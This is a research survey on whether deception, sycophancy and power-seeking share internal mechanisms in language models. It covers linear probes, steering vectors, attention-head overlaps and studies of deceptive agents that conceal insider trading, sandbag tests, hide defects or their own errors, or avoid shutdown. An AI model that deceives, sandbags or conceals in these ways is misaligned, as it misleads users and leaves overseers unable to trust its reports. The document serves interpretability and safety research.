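# Whether deception, sycophancy and power-seeking have unified internal mechanisms in language models

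## What is being asked, and how probes and steering vectors work

Safety researchers look for deception, sycophancy and power-seeking in large language models. Roughly, a deceptive model misleads someone about what it has grounds to think true, a sycophantic one flatters its user or agrees at the cost of accuracy, and a power-seeking one tries to gain influence or control. A model's written output does not always reveal these behaviours, so researchers also examine its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. They train probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from the activations, and they build steering vectors, which they add to the activations to change what the model does. Researchers usually name these tools after the whole concept, as in "deception probe" or "sycophancy vector", but the name is not evidence that the concept corresponds to one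 thing inside the model.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a deception probe on simple facts about the world, with the model instructed to play either an honest or a dishonest person. They then used the probe to check whether a model was concealing insider trading. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probe generalized surprisingly well, though it also flagged some honest answers.

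The training data contained only instructions to play a part, with no money at stake and nobody to deceive, so the probe's success in the new situation could have several explanations. The model may compute the same thing in both situations, something like an intention to mislead, which produces the lie each time. But the probe would work just as well if the model only represented that dishonesty was occurring and produced its lies through some other mechanism. It could even work well by detecting a property that tends to accompany lying, such as inventing information rather than recalling it.

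### What could be shared

The insider-trading case is about contexts, meaning the kinds of situation in which a behaviour occurs. It raises the question of whether deception works the same way when a prompt orders it as when the model only has an incentive to deceive. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, tested this on one model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, using scenarios of both kinds.

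Researchers can also hold the context fixed and ask whether subtypes of a behavior share a mechanism. Luikham, for example, scored making up a falsehood separately from leaving out an awkward fact, though both are deception. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use tools, divides deception into falsification, concealment and equivocation. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues separate agreeing with a user's false claim from praising the user, and ask whether one mechanism underlies both.

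Another question is whether deception, sycophancy and power-seeking have anything in common. Suppose a model answers a question correctly, then switches to a wrong answer when a user who claims a doctorate prefers it. This looks like both sycophancy and lying. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) includes a dataset of such cases, called "sycophantic lying".

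Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A model could use the same mechanism to deceive whether it is instructed to or has an incentive to, yet use different mechanisms for fabrication and omission. Two concepts could also share a mechanism in only one subtype.

"Shared" can also mean three things of increasing strength. The weakest claim is of a *shared signal*, where one probe can detect a property in several contexts, whether or not the model uses that property there. A claim of *shared components* says that the same parts of the network are used in several contexts, though their outputs may differ each time. The strongest claim is of a *shared mechanism*, where the same internal variable, computed by the same parts, causes the behaviour in several contexts. A shared signal is enough for someone who only wants to detect insider trading, as long as the signal stays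 reliable. Someone who hopes to stop both role-played and real lies by removing deception from the model is assuming a shared mechanism.

### Reading and changing activations

A language model of the usual design, a transformer, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. In Llama-3.3-70B, the main model that Ying and colleagues studied, the list has 8,192 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to the vector it receives. Vennemeyer and colleagues write one layer as two additions:

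h′ = h + Attn(LN(h))

h_next = h′ + MLP(LN(h′))

Here h is the vector at one token position, LN is a rescaling step, Attn is attention, and MLP is a small network that processes each position separately. The running sum is the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from it and adds its output to it, so it is the natural place to look for information that later layers might use.

Attention moves information between positions, using many *attention heads* in parallel. *DISCO* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2025) describes how each head works. The head computes a query, a key and a value for every position. It compares the current position's query with the keys at that position and earlier ones to get a set of weights, softmax(QKᵀ/√d), where d is the size of the head's vectors. It then sums the values using those weights, multiplies the sum by another matrix, and adds the result to the residual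 stream. When a user has stated a wrong answer, for example, some head has to carry that information to where the model writes its reply. If the same head did this in both flattery and lying, the two would share a component, even if the vectors it wrote pointed in different directions.

A *direction* is a vector in activation space along which some property varies. The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to directions, in either a weak form (some features are directions) or a strong form (all or nearly all are). The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) finds much better support for the weak form, but even the weak form leaves much open. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) lists several properties that a feature's direction may or may not have, including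 universality, which means that the same direction works across contexts. A feature can be perfectly linear within each context and still lack universality, because its direction can differ between contexts.

There are two common ways to find a direction. Both start from positive examples, which show the behaviour, and negative examples, which do not. The difference-of-means method averages the activations of each group and subtracts:

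θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Bajwa and Poesio (2026) explain in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* that the probe scores a new activation x by its projection θ·x, where θ is the positive group's mean activation minus the negative group's. They add that on matched pairs, this subtraction cancels whatever the two members have in common. Suppose activations had only two entries, and the positive group averaged (3, 1) while the negative group averaged (1, 1). Then θ would be (2, 0), and only the first entry would affect the score.

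The other method is logistic regression. It fits weights w and an offset b so that σ(w·x + b), a number between 0 and 1, is high for positive examples and low for negative ones. The direction is w. Logistic regression looks for the direction that best separates the two groups, while the difference of means is the difference between their averages, so the two methods can give quite different directions on the same data. With either method, the researcher must also decide whether to average over the tokens in a reply or use only the last one.

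The usual measure of a probe is its *AUROC*, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Chance gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value well below 0.5 means the probe ranks the examples backwards. AUROC doesn't show how well a probe works at a particular threshold, the score above which it flags an example. The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* reached an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs with a threshold that wrongly flagged 2% of neutral turns, and only 18.9% with one that wrongly flagged 1%.

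*Transfer* is how well a probe or steering vector from one context works in another. It can be asymmetric. Luikham's probes transferred better from spontaneous to instructed deception than the reverse.

To steer, one adds a multiple of the direction to the residual stream while the model runs:

h_steered = h + αw

A positive α promotes the behaviour and a negative α suppresses it. Bajwa and Poesio scale their vectors so that α = 1 moves the average negative activation exactly onto the average positive one. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) asked a model what it thought of eating only dessert at every meal. The model called this a great idea when they added their sycophancy vector, and explained why dessert makes a bad diet when they subtracted it. They also found that larger multiples degrade the text, so a steering result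 means little unless the output stays coherent.

*Ablation* removes something to see what changes. One can switch off a head, or delete a direction v from the activations by projection:

h_ablated = h − (h·v / ‖v‖²) v

Projecting out v = (2, 0) changes the activation (3, 1) to (0, 1). Removing one direction often leaves others that a new probe can use to recover the same property. The goal of *concept erasure* is therefore to remove everything a linear probe could use. One way, which Ying and colleagues build on, is to train a probe, project out its direction, train another on what remains, and repeat.

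Reading, steering and ablation can give different results for the same concept. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) tested all three on utility, roughly how pleasant a described situation is, in a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The direction found by logistic regression classified situations most accurately, but strengthening or suppressing it had little or no effect on the model's writing. Another direction, taken from the difference between two prompts, classified and steered well, but removing it caused no noticeable drop in accuracy. So a direction that classifies a concept accurately may have little or no effect on the model's output, and one that steers the model may still not be something the model relies on, which is harder to spot.

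### From a label to a dataset

None of this machinery has any notion of deception or power. A direction gets its name from the examples that went into it.

For deception, the standard pair of prompts differs only in the instruction. One asks the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other asks it to pretend to be a deceptive one. Both continue with the same words, "The blue whale is the...", which the researchers cut off while the statement could still turn out true or false. Strictly speaking, a probe trained on these pairs learns to separate two roles set up by the prompt, because the researchers supply the words and the model never tells a lie. Natarajan and colleagues nevertheless take the resulting direction to capture an intent to deceive.

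The sycophancy pair keeps the user's message fixed and changes the reply. In an example from Vennemeyer and colleagues, the user believes that 18 − 12 = 5 and asks what the model thinks; the sycophantic reply is 5 and the candid reply is 6. They keep only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, so that mistakes made from ignorance aren't counted as sycophancy. Bajwa and Poesio reuse these data and also include honest agreement with a correct user among the negative examples (29% of them), because otherwise a probe could succeed by detecting any agreement.

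For power-seeking, Torop and colleagues give the example of asking a model whether it would accept a seat in the United States Senate. In the positive answer, the model accepts in order to gain influence, and in the negative answer, it declines because the seat carries too much power. Zou and colleagues similarly contrast an ambitious, power-seeking person with a docile, power-averse one. A vector built from such pairs runs from aversion to power to desire for it, with indifference somewhere in the middle. In the Senate example, it also runs from "no" to "yes".

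Each label covers several different situations. Natarajan and colleagues work with a list of 16 types of deception that includes white lies, bluffs, forgery and backstabbing. The sycophancy vector of Panickssery and colleagues comes from two question sets, one about opinions on language-processing research and one about politics. The vector had surprisingly little effect on multiple-choice questions in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, where the average probability of the sycophantic answer was 0.63 without steering and 0.60 with the vector added. By contrast, adding the hallucination vector raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.54 to 0.78. Mixing the two question sets may or may not explain the sycophancy vector's weak effect. Neither set covers a model that gives up a correct answer when the user objects. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language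 Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate behaviour from deferring to a claim in the prompt.

Power-seeking is defined even more loosely. Zou and colleagues used a dataset that covers ten kinds of power, including coercive, economic, military and expert power. The rubric in *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) counts any willingness to gain influence as power-seeking, however altruistic the motive. Torop and colleagues use a rubric that reserves the top score for answers that pursue power with no thought for ethical risks, and gives a lower score to those that accept power on ethical conditions. The same steering vector could therefore score well on one rubric and less well on the other without any change in the model.

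### One vector per behaviour

Researchers have been building one vector for each named behaviour since 2023. That year, Zou and colleagues gave the name *representation engineering* to a top-down approach that studies whole patterns of activation, whereas much earlier work had tried to trace individual neurons and circuits. They extracted directions for concepts including honesty, morality and power, and concluded that models have a consistent internal concept of truth. Within months, Panickssery and colleagues followed with *contrastive activation addition*, which averages the activation difference over many matched pairs of multiple-choice answers. They made vectors for seven behaviours in Llama 2 chat models: coordination with other AIs, corrigibility (accepting correction or changes to one's goals), hallucination, myopic reward, survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal. Each vector took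 less than five minutes to make on a single graphics processor, and the method spread.

Early on, Zou and colleagues noticed that their lie detector also responded when a model was only considering the consequences of a lie, and suggested that different forms of dishonest thinking might need specialised detectors. Braun later built vectors for the same behaviours from seven different styles of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but steered about equally well, so the vector found for a behaviour depends at least partly on the style of prompt used to build it. Vennemeyer and colleagues observed that much of the sycophancy literature had assumed a single mechanism, while other papers had assumed several. In July 2026, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reported that nobody had yet tried to divide sycophantic agreement itself into subtypes.

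## The view that sycophancy and lying share a mechanism

A model that knows the right answer but gives a wrong one to please a user comes close to lying, and the simplest explanation would be that the same mechanism produces sycophancy and lying. This would require deception to work in much the same way whether the model is prompted to deceive or has its own incentive, and sycophantic agreement to use the same components. The evidence on deception comes from probes and steering vectors that keep working in new situations. The evidence that sycophancy shares the mechanism comes mainly from one study of attention heads.

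### A deception probe that transfers

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their probe on half-finished statements of fact, using one layer of Llama-3.3-70B. Besides the insider-trading agent, they tested it on role-played characters with a reason to lie and on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Bajwa and Poesio report that it had an AUROC of 0.964 on the role-play scenarios. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) repeated the role-play test and got 0.963. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary exchanges, the repeated probe caught 86.7% of the lies, which is good transfer from such different training data.

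Smaller models give weaker results. Bajwa and Poesio trained the same kind of probe on Llama-3.1-8B, and it scored 0.706 on the role-play scenarios. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) used the same model but trained the probe on the role-play lies. That probe scored 0.874 on one insider-trading dataset, 0.706 on another and 0.606 on sandbagging.

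They also found a better probe. They split the training activations into principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and searched for the few components that helped most on each new dataset. A probe restricted to about 14 of them reached 0.929 on the harder insider-trading set and 0.832 on sandbagging. The search used labelled examples from the new datasets, so it wouldn't help with a kind of deception that nobody has seen yet. But the probe's weights were still learned only from role-play, so role-played lies and concealed trades share a signal that a probe can read. An ordinary probe mixes that signal with features specific to its training data.

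*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports wider transfer. Probes trained only on what it calls contextual falsehoods also detected introspective ones. The AUROC was 0.997 in one test where models falsely denied having a hidden goal, but only 0.63 for a model that sandbagged on mathematics, so sandbagging was hard to detect here too.

Luikham compared the directions for instructed and spontaneous deception in Llama-3.1-70B by their cosine, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, against about 0.01 by chance. Luikham then added the instructed fabrication direction while the model answered prompts that gave it an incentive to lie but no instruction to. The average fabrication score rose from 6 to 85 out of 100. Subtracting the direction turned 97% of the spontaneous fabrications into honest answers. Random vectors did the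 same to 35% of them, so part of the effect, but not most of it, comes from disturbing the model at all. This is causal evidence that the two kinds of deception have something in common, although with a cosine of about 0.5 they could still differ considerably.

It is less clear what the probes trained on instructions detect. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, told Gemma 3 models to answer questions falsely and found that in 29–41% of cases they gave the correct answer anyway. The probe scored these failed lies as highly as the successful ones, with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.998 respectively in the 4-billion-parameter model. The probe evidently responded to the instruction, or to an intention that the instruction created, whether or not the model lied. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a starker control, in which probes could still distinguish the instructions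 when the researchers inserted replies that stated no answer.

A probe that detected only instructions to lie would find nothing in the insider-trading case, because no prompt tells that agent to lie. So Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe must detect something else as well. Natarajan and colleagues trained separate probes for different types of deception, and many of these also detected types they were not trained on. The researchers therefore suspect that their probes partly capture a shared signal of deceptive intent.

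### Attention heads common to sycophancy and lying

None of those experiments tested sycophancy. Pandey (2026) tested it in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, using twelve open models from five companies, with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. If a user believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the model agrees, the model may have failed to register the error, or it may have registered the error and agreed anyway. Pandey argues for the second explanation, and holds that the same attention heads register the error and are involved in lying.

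The study compares three tasks. In the sycophancy task, a user proposes an answer to a trivia question and asks whether it is correct. The proposed answer is wrong in half of the prompts. In the "factual lying" task, the model must say whether a statement is true or false, and half of the statements are false. In the instructed-lying task, one prompt tells the model to be dishonest and assert a particular wrong answer, and a matching prompt asks for the truth. The tasks use different trivia questions, so shared names and facts cannot explain any overlap between them.

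Pandey then ranks the attention heads separately for each task, by how much each head's output differs between the two kinds of prompt:

w = ‖W_O(v̄⁺ − v̄⁻)‖

Here v̄⁺ and v̄⁻ are the head's average outputs at the last token of the positive and negative prompts, and W_O is the head's output matrix. In the sycophancy task, a head scores highly if what it writes depends strongly on whether the user is wrong.

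Next, Pandey took the top K heads for each task, where K is the square root of the total number of heads, rounded up. Two random lists of that length would have about one head in common. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, so K is 15, and 13 of its top 15 heads for sycophancy were also in the top 15 for factual lying. Across the twelve models, the shared fraction ranged from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%. The overlap could arise just because both tasks rely on the same layers, so Pandey also shuffled the head labels within each layer on eight of the models. Shuffling almost never produced as much overlap (p < 0.0001).

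Two tasks could still use the same heads in different ways. To check this, Pandey used *path patching*, which tests one connection, or edge, at a time. It first runs the model on a correct claim and stores the activations. It then runs the model on a wrong claim, but replaces the signal that one head sends to a later head, or directly to the output, with the stored version. The edge's effect is how far this replacement moves the model's answer towards its answer to the correct claim. Repeating this over many edges gives a list of effects for each task.

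On Gemma-2-2B, the lists for sycophancy and factual lying had a correlation of 0.993 over 275 edges. When instructed lying was added, the correlations between pairs of tasks were 0.973 to 0.996 over 216 edges. On Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, they were 0.988 to 0.995. A few very strong edges could account for correlations this high, but only if the same edges were strongest in each task.

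Pandey also silenced the heads by setting their output to zero. On Gemma-2-2B, silencing the 13 shared heads raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on the true-or-false task changed only from 69% to 70%. Silencing other heads with equally large output matrices had less than a sixth of the effect on the model's preference for agreeing. Pandey concludes that these heads control deference rather than knowledge.

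The heads also remain after training that makes a model less sycophantic. Meta built Llama-3.3-70B from the same base model as Llama-3.1-70B but changed the later training, and the rate of sycophantic agreement fell from 39% to 3.5%. The number of shared heads among the top 72 only fell from 57 to 51. Pandey then ran a more controlled test, training two small models on 1,000 pairs of replies, with the honest reply in each pair marked as preferred. Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B. Pandey fitted a probe to the sycophancy prompts before and after this training, and tested it each time on the true and false statements. Its AUROC went from 0.844 to 0.836.

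That transfer is decent but uneven, at 0.83 to 0.85 on three models but only 0.61 on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Pandey thinks a monitor would need about 0.9. Using a different method, Ying and colleagues found that truth probes largely fail on sycophantic lying.

The results differed when the user stated an opinion, such as that pineapple belongs on pizza, rather than a factual claim. Some heads ranked near the top for all three tasks, at 51 to 1,755 times the rate expected by chance, though that rate is so low that on Gemma-2-2B this amounted to four heads. But the direction for opinions was nearly perpendicular to the direction for factual errors, with a cosine below 0.14 in absolute value. By comparison, the average cosine between individual heads' outputs for sycophancy and for factual lying ranged from 0.43 to 0.81, depending on the model. Silencing the heads common to all three tasks had small effects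 on agreement with opinions, and the sign of these effects varied between models.

Opinion agreement therefore shares components with factual sycophancy, but there is no evidence of a shared mechanism. Even if Pandey is right about lying, the result would apply only to agreement with factual errors, which is one subtype of sycophancy.

### Detecting an error and deciding to deceive

A problem with the comparison is that the factual-lying task doesn't involve lying. The model reads a statement and judges whether it is true. Pandey acknowledges this and defines "lying" as a signal that distinguishes true from false assertions, with no claim about intent. The sycophancy task similarly compares prompts where the user is wrong with prompts where the user is right, rather than sycophantic replies with candid ones. Both rankings therefore pick out heads that respond to an error in the prompt, and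 it would be surprising if they didn't overlap.

Pandey's own controls fit this reading. When Pandey replaced the factual-lying task with another question-answering task that still required judging correctness, the overlap on Gemma-2-2B stayed at 13 of 15 heads. Removing that judgement cut the overlap to 5. Pandey argues convincingly from this that the overlap isn't just due to a few heads that are active in every task. But the result also suggests that the tasks have error detection in common.

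A model must detect an error both to deceive someone about it and to correct it honestly. Suppose a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and two models both detect the error, but one corrects the user and the other agrees. Something other than error detection must make the second model deceptive. The shared heads could therefore account for the "know they're wrong" part of Pandey's title without accounting for the "agree anyway" part.

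The silencing experiment helps distinguish the two possibilities. If the heads carried a decision to go along with the user, silencing them should make the model less sycophantic. Silencing them made Gemma-2-2B much more sycophantic, as one would expect if the model relied on the heads to object. The later training supports the same conclusion. Sycophancy fell tenfold while the heads stayed nearly the same, so training must have changed some other step between registering the error and answering.

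Pandey found signs of such a step in Qwen2.5-72B by removing the small networks (MLPs) from 16 layers, one at a time. Removing the layer 78 MLP strongly changed the model's preference for agreeing but hardly changed the shared heads' output. Some of the computation that determines the answer must therefore bypass these heads.

The results on Qwen3-8B do not fit the pattern. Silencing the shared heads cut sycophancy by 61 percentage points, as one would expect if the heads promoted agreement. But this model was unusual to begin with. Before the heads were silenced, it agreed with every wrong user, and it scored 50% on the true-or-false task, which is no better than guessing if half of the statements are true. A general tendency to say yes could explain both results, and the heads may have contributed to that tendency.

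In a second experiment, whose results are harder to dismiss, Pandey silenced every attention head in the model and then restored the shared ones, starting with the most important. In Gemma-2-2B, restoring two heads raised sycophancy above its normal level. In Phi-4, restoring one head raised it from 1% to 41%. So these heads can produce agreement even when almost all the others are silenced. But a model in that state is very far from normal operation, so I would give this result less weight than the silencing results from intact models.

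Instructed lying is the one task of the three in which the model actually says something false on purpose, so its overlap with sycophancy matters most. Pandey measured it on seven models:

| Model | Heads in each list (K) | Sycophancy and factual lying | Sycophancy and instructed lying | Instructed-lying overlap relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 15 | 13 | 6 | 5.5× |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26 | 16 | 7 | 7.0× |
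| Mistral-7B | 32 | 24 | 11 | 11.0× |
| Qwen3-8B | 34 | 25 | 25 | 24.9× |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 23 | 20 | 20.0× |
| Phi-4 | 40 | 16 | 10 | 10.0× |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 72 | 51 | 26 | 25.7× |

The overlap is smaller than for factual lying on every model except Qwen3-8B, and on the Gemma models it is close to that of unrelated tasks. Pandey's unrelated control tasks, on sentiment and topic, overlapped with sycophancy at 4 to 7 times chance. The overlaps on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at 5.5 and 7 times chance, fall within that range. On Gemma-2-2B, instructed lying shared six heads with sycophancy, one more than the control task that involved no judgement of correctness.

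The other five models are above the range, some far above it. But the multiple of chance grows with model size even when the shared fraction stays the same, so the larger figures partly reflect larger models. The prompts also differ in more than honesty, since only the lying prompt contains a wrong answer and an order to assert it.

Path patching on Gemma-2-2B gives a better result for instructed lying, whose edge effects correlate closely with those of the other tasks. At 70 billion parameters, Pandey could test only the heads' direct effects on the output. In Llama-3.3-70B, the shared heads restored the original answer 2,248 times as effectively as other heads for sycophancy and 1,732 times as effectively for factual lying, but only 6 times as effectively for instructed lying.

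The largest models do not seem to depend on the shared heads, which is a further difficulty for this view. Pandey replaced the heads' outputs with their averages, a gentler intervention than setting them to zero. This changed sycophancy in Llama-3.1-70B by 3.5 percentage points, which was indistinguishable from the effect of replacing random heads. Pandey attributes this result to redundancy, since the 57 heads are about 1% of the total and others may perform the same function.

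Other interventions worked at this scale. Copying the shared heads' activations from a run with a correct claim moved the answer in the expected direction. Projecting the sycophancy direction out of the whole residual stream raised sycophancy by 10.5 points in Llama-3.1-70B and 27 points in Llama-3.3-70B. Zeroing the heads in Llama-3.3-70B also shifted the model's preference towards agreeing. The direction therefore seems to matter in large models, but the claim that a particular small set of heads is responsible is much weaker for them than for Gemma-2-2B.

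Deception probes can also flag errors as deception. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points out that some probes presented as deception detectors are in effect trained on data for detecting lies. *Position* (2026) found that deception probes often flagged falsehoods that deceive nobody, such as sarcasm, games in which only wrong answers count, and an actor rehearsing a deceptive line.

### Transfer across formats, languages and model families

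Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, tried to separate lying from being wrong by training two GPT-2 models. The first learned to answer questions correctly unless a trigger word appeared, and the second learned to give only the wrong answers. Both models can produce the same false answer, but only the first has also learned the correct one.

Nyoma compared them by treating the activations for each reply as a matrix and calculating its *residual rank*:

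RR = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

The σ's are the matrix's singular values, which measure how much of it lies along each of its main directions, in decreasing order. A high residual rank means that eight directions leave out much of the matrix. In the smaller GPT-2, the average residual rank was 0.165 for triggered lies, 0.077 for the model that had learned only wrong answers and 0.076 for honest answers. Nyoma interprets the higher figure as a conflict between what the model has learned and what it writes. Wrong answers alone cannot explain the higher figure, since both models gave them. The trigger word might explain it, because only the lying prompts contained that word.

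The evidence on transfer comes from a separate set of experiments, which used linear probes on ordinary chat models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Different model families have activation vectors of different lengths, so a probe trained on one family cannot be applied directly to another. Nyoma avoided this problem by describing each activation by its cosine similarity to the same model's activations on 48 neutral prompts. Each activation becomes a list of 48 numbers, whatever the model, so a probe trained on one model's lists can score another's.

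Nyoma asked models from the Qwen, Phi and SmolLM families to give false answers as part of a story. Probes trained on one family detected lies in another with an average AUROC of 0.933. In a second format, the model had to bluff an opponent into believing something false. When both the format and the family differed between training and testing, the average was still 0.821. A probe trained on English lies in Qwen2.5-1.5B also scored 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German.

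The lying prompts were longer than the honest ones, however, and a probe might detect length. Nyoma therefore padded the honest prompts with neutral filler until the lengths matched. The result across languages stayed at 1.000, and transfer between Qwen and SmolLM was still 0.87 to 0.90. Transfer involving Phi-3 collapsed or reversed, with the score from Qwen to Phi-3 falling from 0.96 to nearly 0. A score near 0 means that the two groups still differed, but in the opposite direction. The filler changed Phi-3's activations unusually strongly, and Nyoma leaves the case unresolved.

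Padding removes the difference in length, but every lying prompt still sets up a story or game built around saying false things, and the honest prompts do not. Because the probe transfers between formats, it probably doesn't depend on particular wording, but it could be detecting this setup, which may be common to both formats and all five languages. These experiments also do not cover sycophancy. When Nyoma applied social pressure without a story, Qwen gave the wrong answer on only 1 of 27 facts that it could otherwise state correctly, which left almost no sycophantic answers to study.

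Nyoma tried to control lying in Qwen2.5-1.5B by steering with the deception direction, but failed. Nyoma added the direction while the model answered eight questions it normally got right, and at first counted eight successes because the correct word disappeared each time. But the answers were incoherent or in the style of fiction, and none contained a plausible lie. Subtracting the direction from deceptive runs never made the model answer truthfully. In this model, the direction is a shared signal with no demonstrated role in producing lies.

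### A direction that detects and corrects deception

In *Caught and Corrected*, Glover found that steering worked much better in larger models. Glover wrote 48 scenarios in which a model learns an awkward fact and then faces a direct question about it. In one, a sales assistant knows that a battery is defective; in another, an agent has to report its own error rate. No prompt told the models to lie, but all four lied in a substantial share of runs. A language model graded about 6,900 replies, and Glover took the difference of means between the deceptive and honest ones.

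Glover tested the direction as a detector by ranking deceptive replies only against honest replies to the same scenario, so a probe could not raise its score by recognising which scenarios tend to elicit lies. The AUROC was 0.84 for Gemma-3-4B, 0.97 for Gemma-3-12B, and 0.92 for both Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B.

Glover then steered against the direction while explicitly instructing the model in the prompt to keep the problem hidden. Without steering, 0% to 7% of replies were honest. With steering, 77% were honest in the smallest model and 88% to 99% in the others. Adding a sentence to the prompt asking for honesty instead produced at most 11% honest replies. Steering against a direction derived entirely from uninstructed deception could therefore override an instruction to deceive, which is stronger evidence than detection alone that the two contexts have something in common.

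The direction detected deception in 17 to 60 layers, depending on the model, but steering worked in only 3 to 9, and steering too strongly produced repetitive nonsense. Nyoma may have failed partly because of model size. The tasks also differed. Nyoma's model had to recall a fact or invent a convincing falsehood, while Glover's models were given the fact and only had to disclose it.

*Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* also reports success with a single direction, extracted once from Llama-3.3-70B. Steering with it raised the model's score on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, from 53.6% to 81.2%, and raised a broadly misaligned version's score from 46.2% to 79.4%. One direction can evidently counteract dishonesty with different origins, but this doesn't show that the dishonesty has one cause, since strong enough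 steering towards disclosure could overcome several.

Glover's examples suggest that this kind of steering promotes disclosure. The defective battery lost about 40% of its capacity in six months, but the steered model told the customer that it "degrades completely" and was "unfixable". The grader marked this reply as fully honest, although it exaggerated the defect it disclosed. Glover's own analysis supports this interpretation, because the direction is almost identical to one built from ratings of concealment alone, with a cosine of at least 0.98.

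This limits how much the result supports the view that sycophancy and lying share a mechanism. Glover found that the probe tends to miss plain falsehoods that involve little concealment, and agreeing with a user that Sydney is the capital of Australia is one of these. The three families of scenarios cover sales, hiding one's own failures and avoiding shutdown, and none of them tests anything like it.

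## The view that each label covers several mechanisms

Glover's direction detected concealment well but tended to miss plain falsehoods. That would be unsurprising if "deception" covered several mechanisms that people group together because the results look alike. The same could be true of sycophancy. Accepting a false claim, endorsing an opinion and flattering someone all please the user, but a model may produce them in different ways.

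A probe that fails to transfer is weak evidence for this view, because probes fail for many reasons. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* uses a better test from cognitive science, the *double dissociation*. Two mental processes count as distinct if either can be impaired while the other stays intact. For a language model, the test is whether each behaviour can be changed without changing the other.

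### Agreement and praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues have the most direct evidence of this kind for sycophancy. They describe each exchange by the user's claim c, the model's answer y and the correct answer y\*. Agreement is sycophantic when y = c but c ≠ y\*, and genuine when y = c = y\*. Praise, such as "You are fantastic", is defined independently of these, and the researchers added it to correct and incorrect answers alike. Their prompts introduce the user as a mathematics professor at Caltech, so praise for solving 18 − 12 is clearly insincere. Some replies contain lukewarm remarks instead, such as "That's a passable question", because otherwise a probe could succeed by detecting any comment about the user.

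The researchers built difference-of-means directions for each behaviour on nine datasets, covering arithmetic, geography, translation and general facts, and compared the main direction for each behaviour across datasets. In layers 2 to 10 of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine of about 0.99, so the model seems to represent only that the reply agrees with the user there. The directions began to diverge around layer 10, reached a cosine of about 0.07 by layer 25, and partly converged again after layer 30. The praise direction stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout, with cosines below 0.2. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

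Steering was selective too. Adding the sycophantic-agreement vector to Qwen3-30B changed the rate of sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over layers, and the other two behaviours by at most 1.0. The praise vector changed praise by 9.3 points and the others by at most 0.4. In Llama-3.1-8B, the praise vector had a much larger effect on praise, 38.8 points, but was less selective, with a side effect of 7.9. Selectivity also depended on the layer. In Qwen3-4B, steering changed praise both noticeably and selectively at only 11% of layers.

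The split between the two kinds of agreement is less informative than it looks. Suppose a model had just one variable for agreement, with direction a, and one for whether the reply is true, with direction t. Relative to the overall average, the four kinds of reply would then have these mean activations:

sycophantic agreement: a − t

genuine agreement: a + t

correct disagreement: −a + t

incorrect disagreement: −a − t

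If the four are equally common, the mean for sycophantic agreement minus the mean for everything else is proportional to a − t. The same calculation for genuine agreement gives a + t. When a and t are perpendicular, the cosine between the two results is

(‖a‖² − ‖t‖²) / (‖a‖² + ‖t‖²)

In early layers, before the model has computed whether the reply is true, t is close to zero and the cosine is close to 1. Once the truth variable is as strong as the agreement variable, the cosine is 0. A single agreement mechanism for both true and false claims could therefore produce the entire fall in the cosine from 0.99 to 0.07. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) counts against reducing sycophancy to agreement plus truth. It found only limited overlap between a sycophancy direction and "truthful" directions from earlier work, which suggests that resisting a user's doubts takes something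 besides representing the truth.

The steering results on the controlled datasets have a similar problem. Because Vennemeyer and colleagues kept only questions that the model could answer, the unsteered model already agreed with nearly every correct claim and almost no incorrect ones. A vector that promoted agreement of any kind would therefore raise sycophantic agreement but not genuine agreement, which was already near its maximum. Subtracting the genuine-agreement vector lowered genuine agreement, but sycophantic agreement was already near zero and could hardly fall further.

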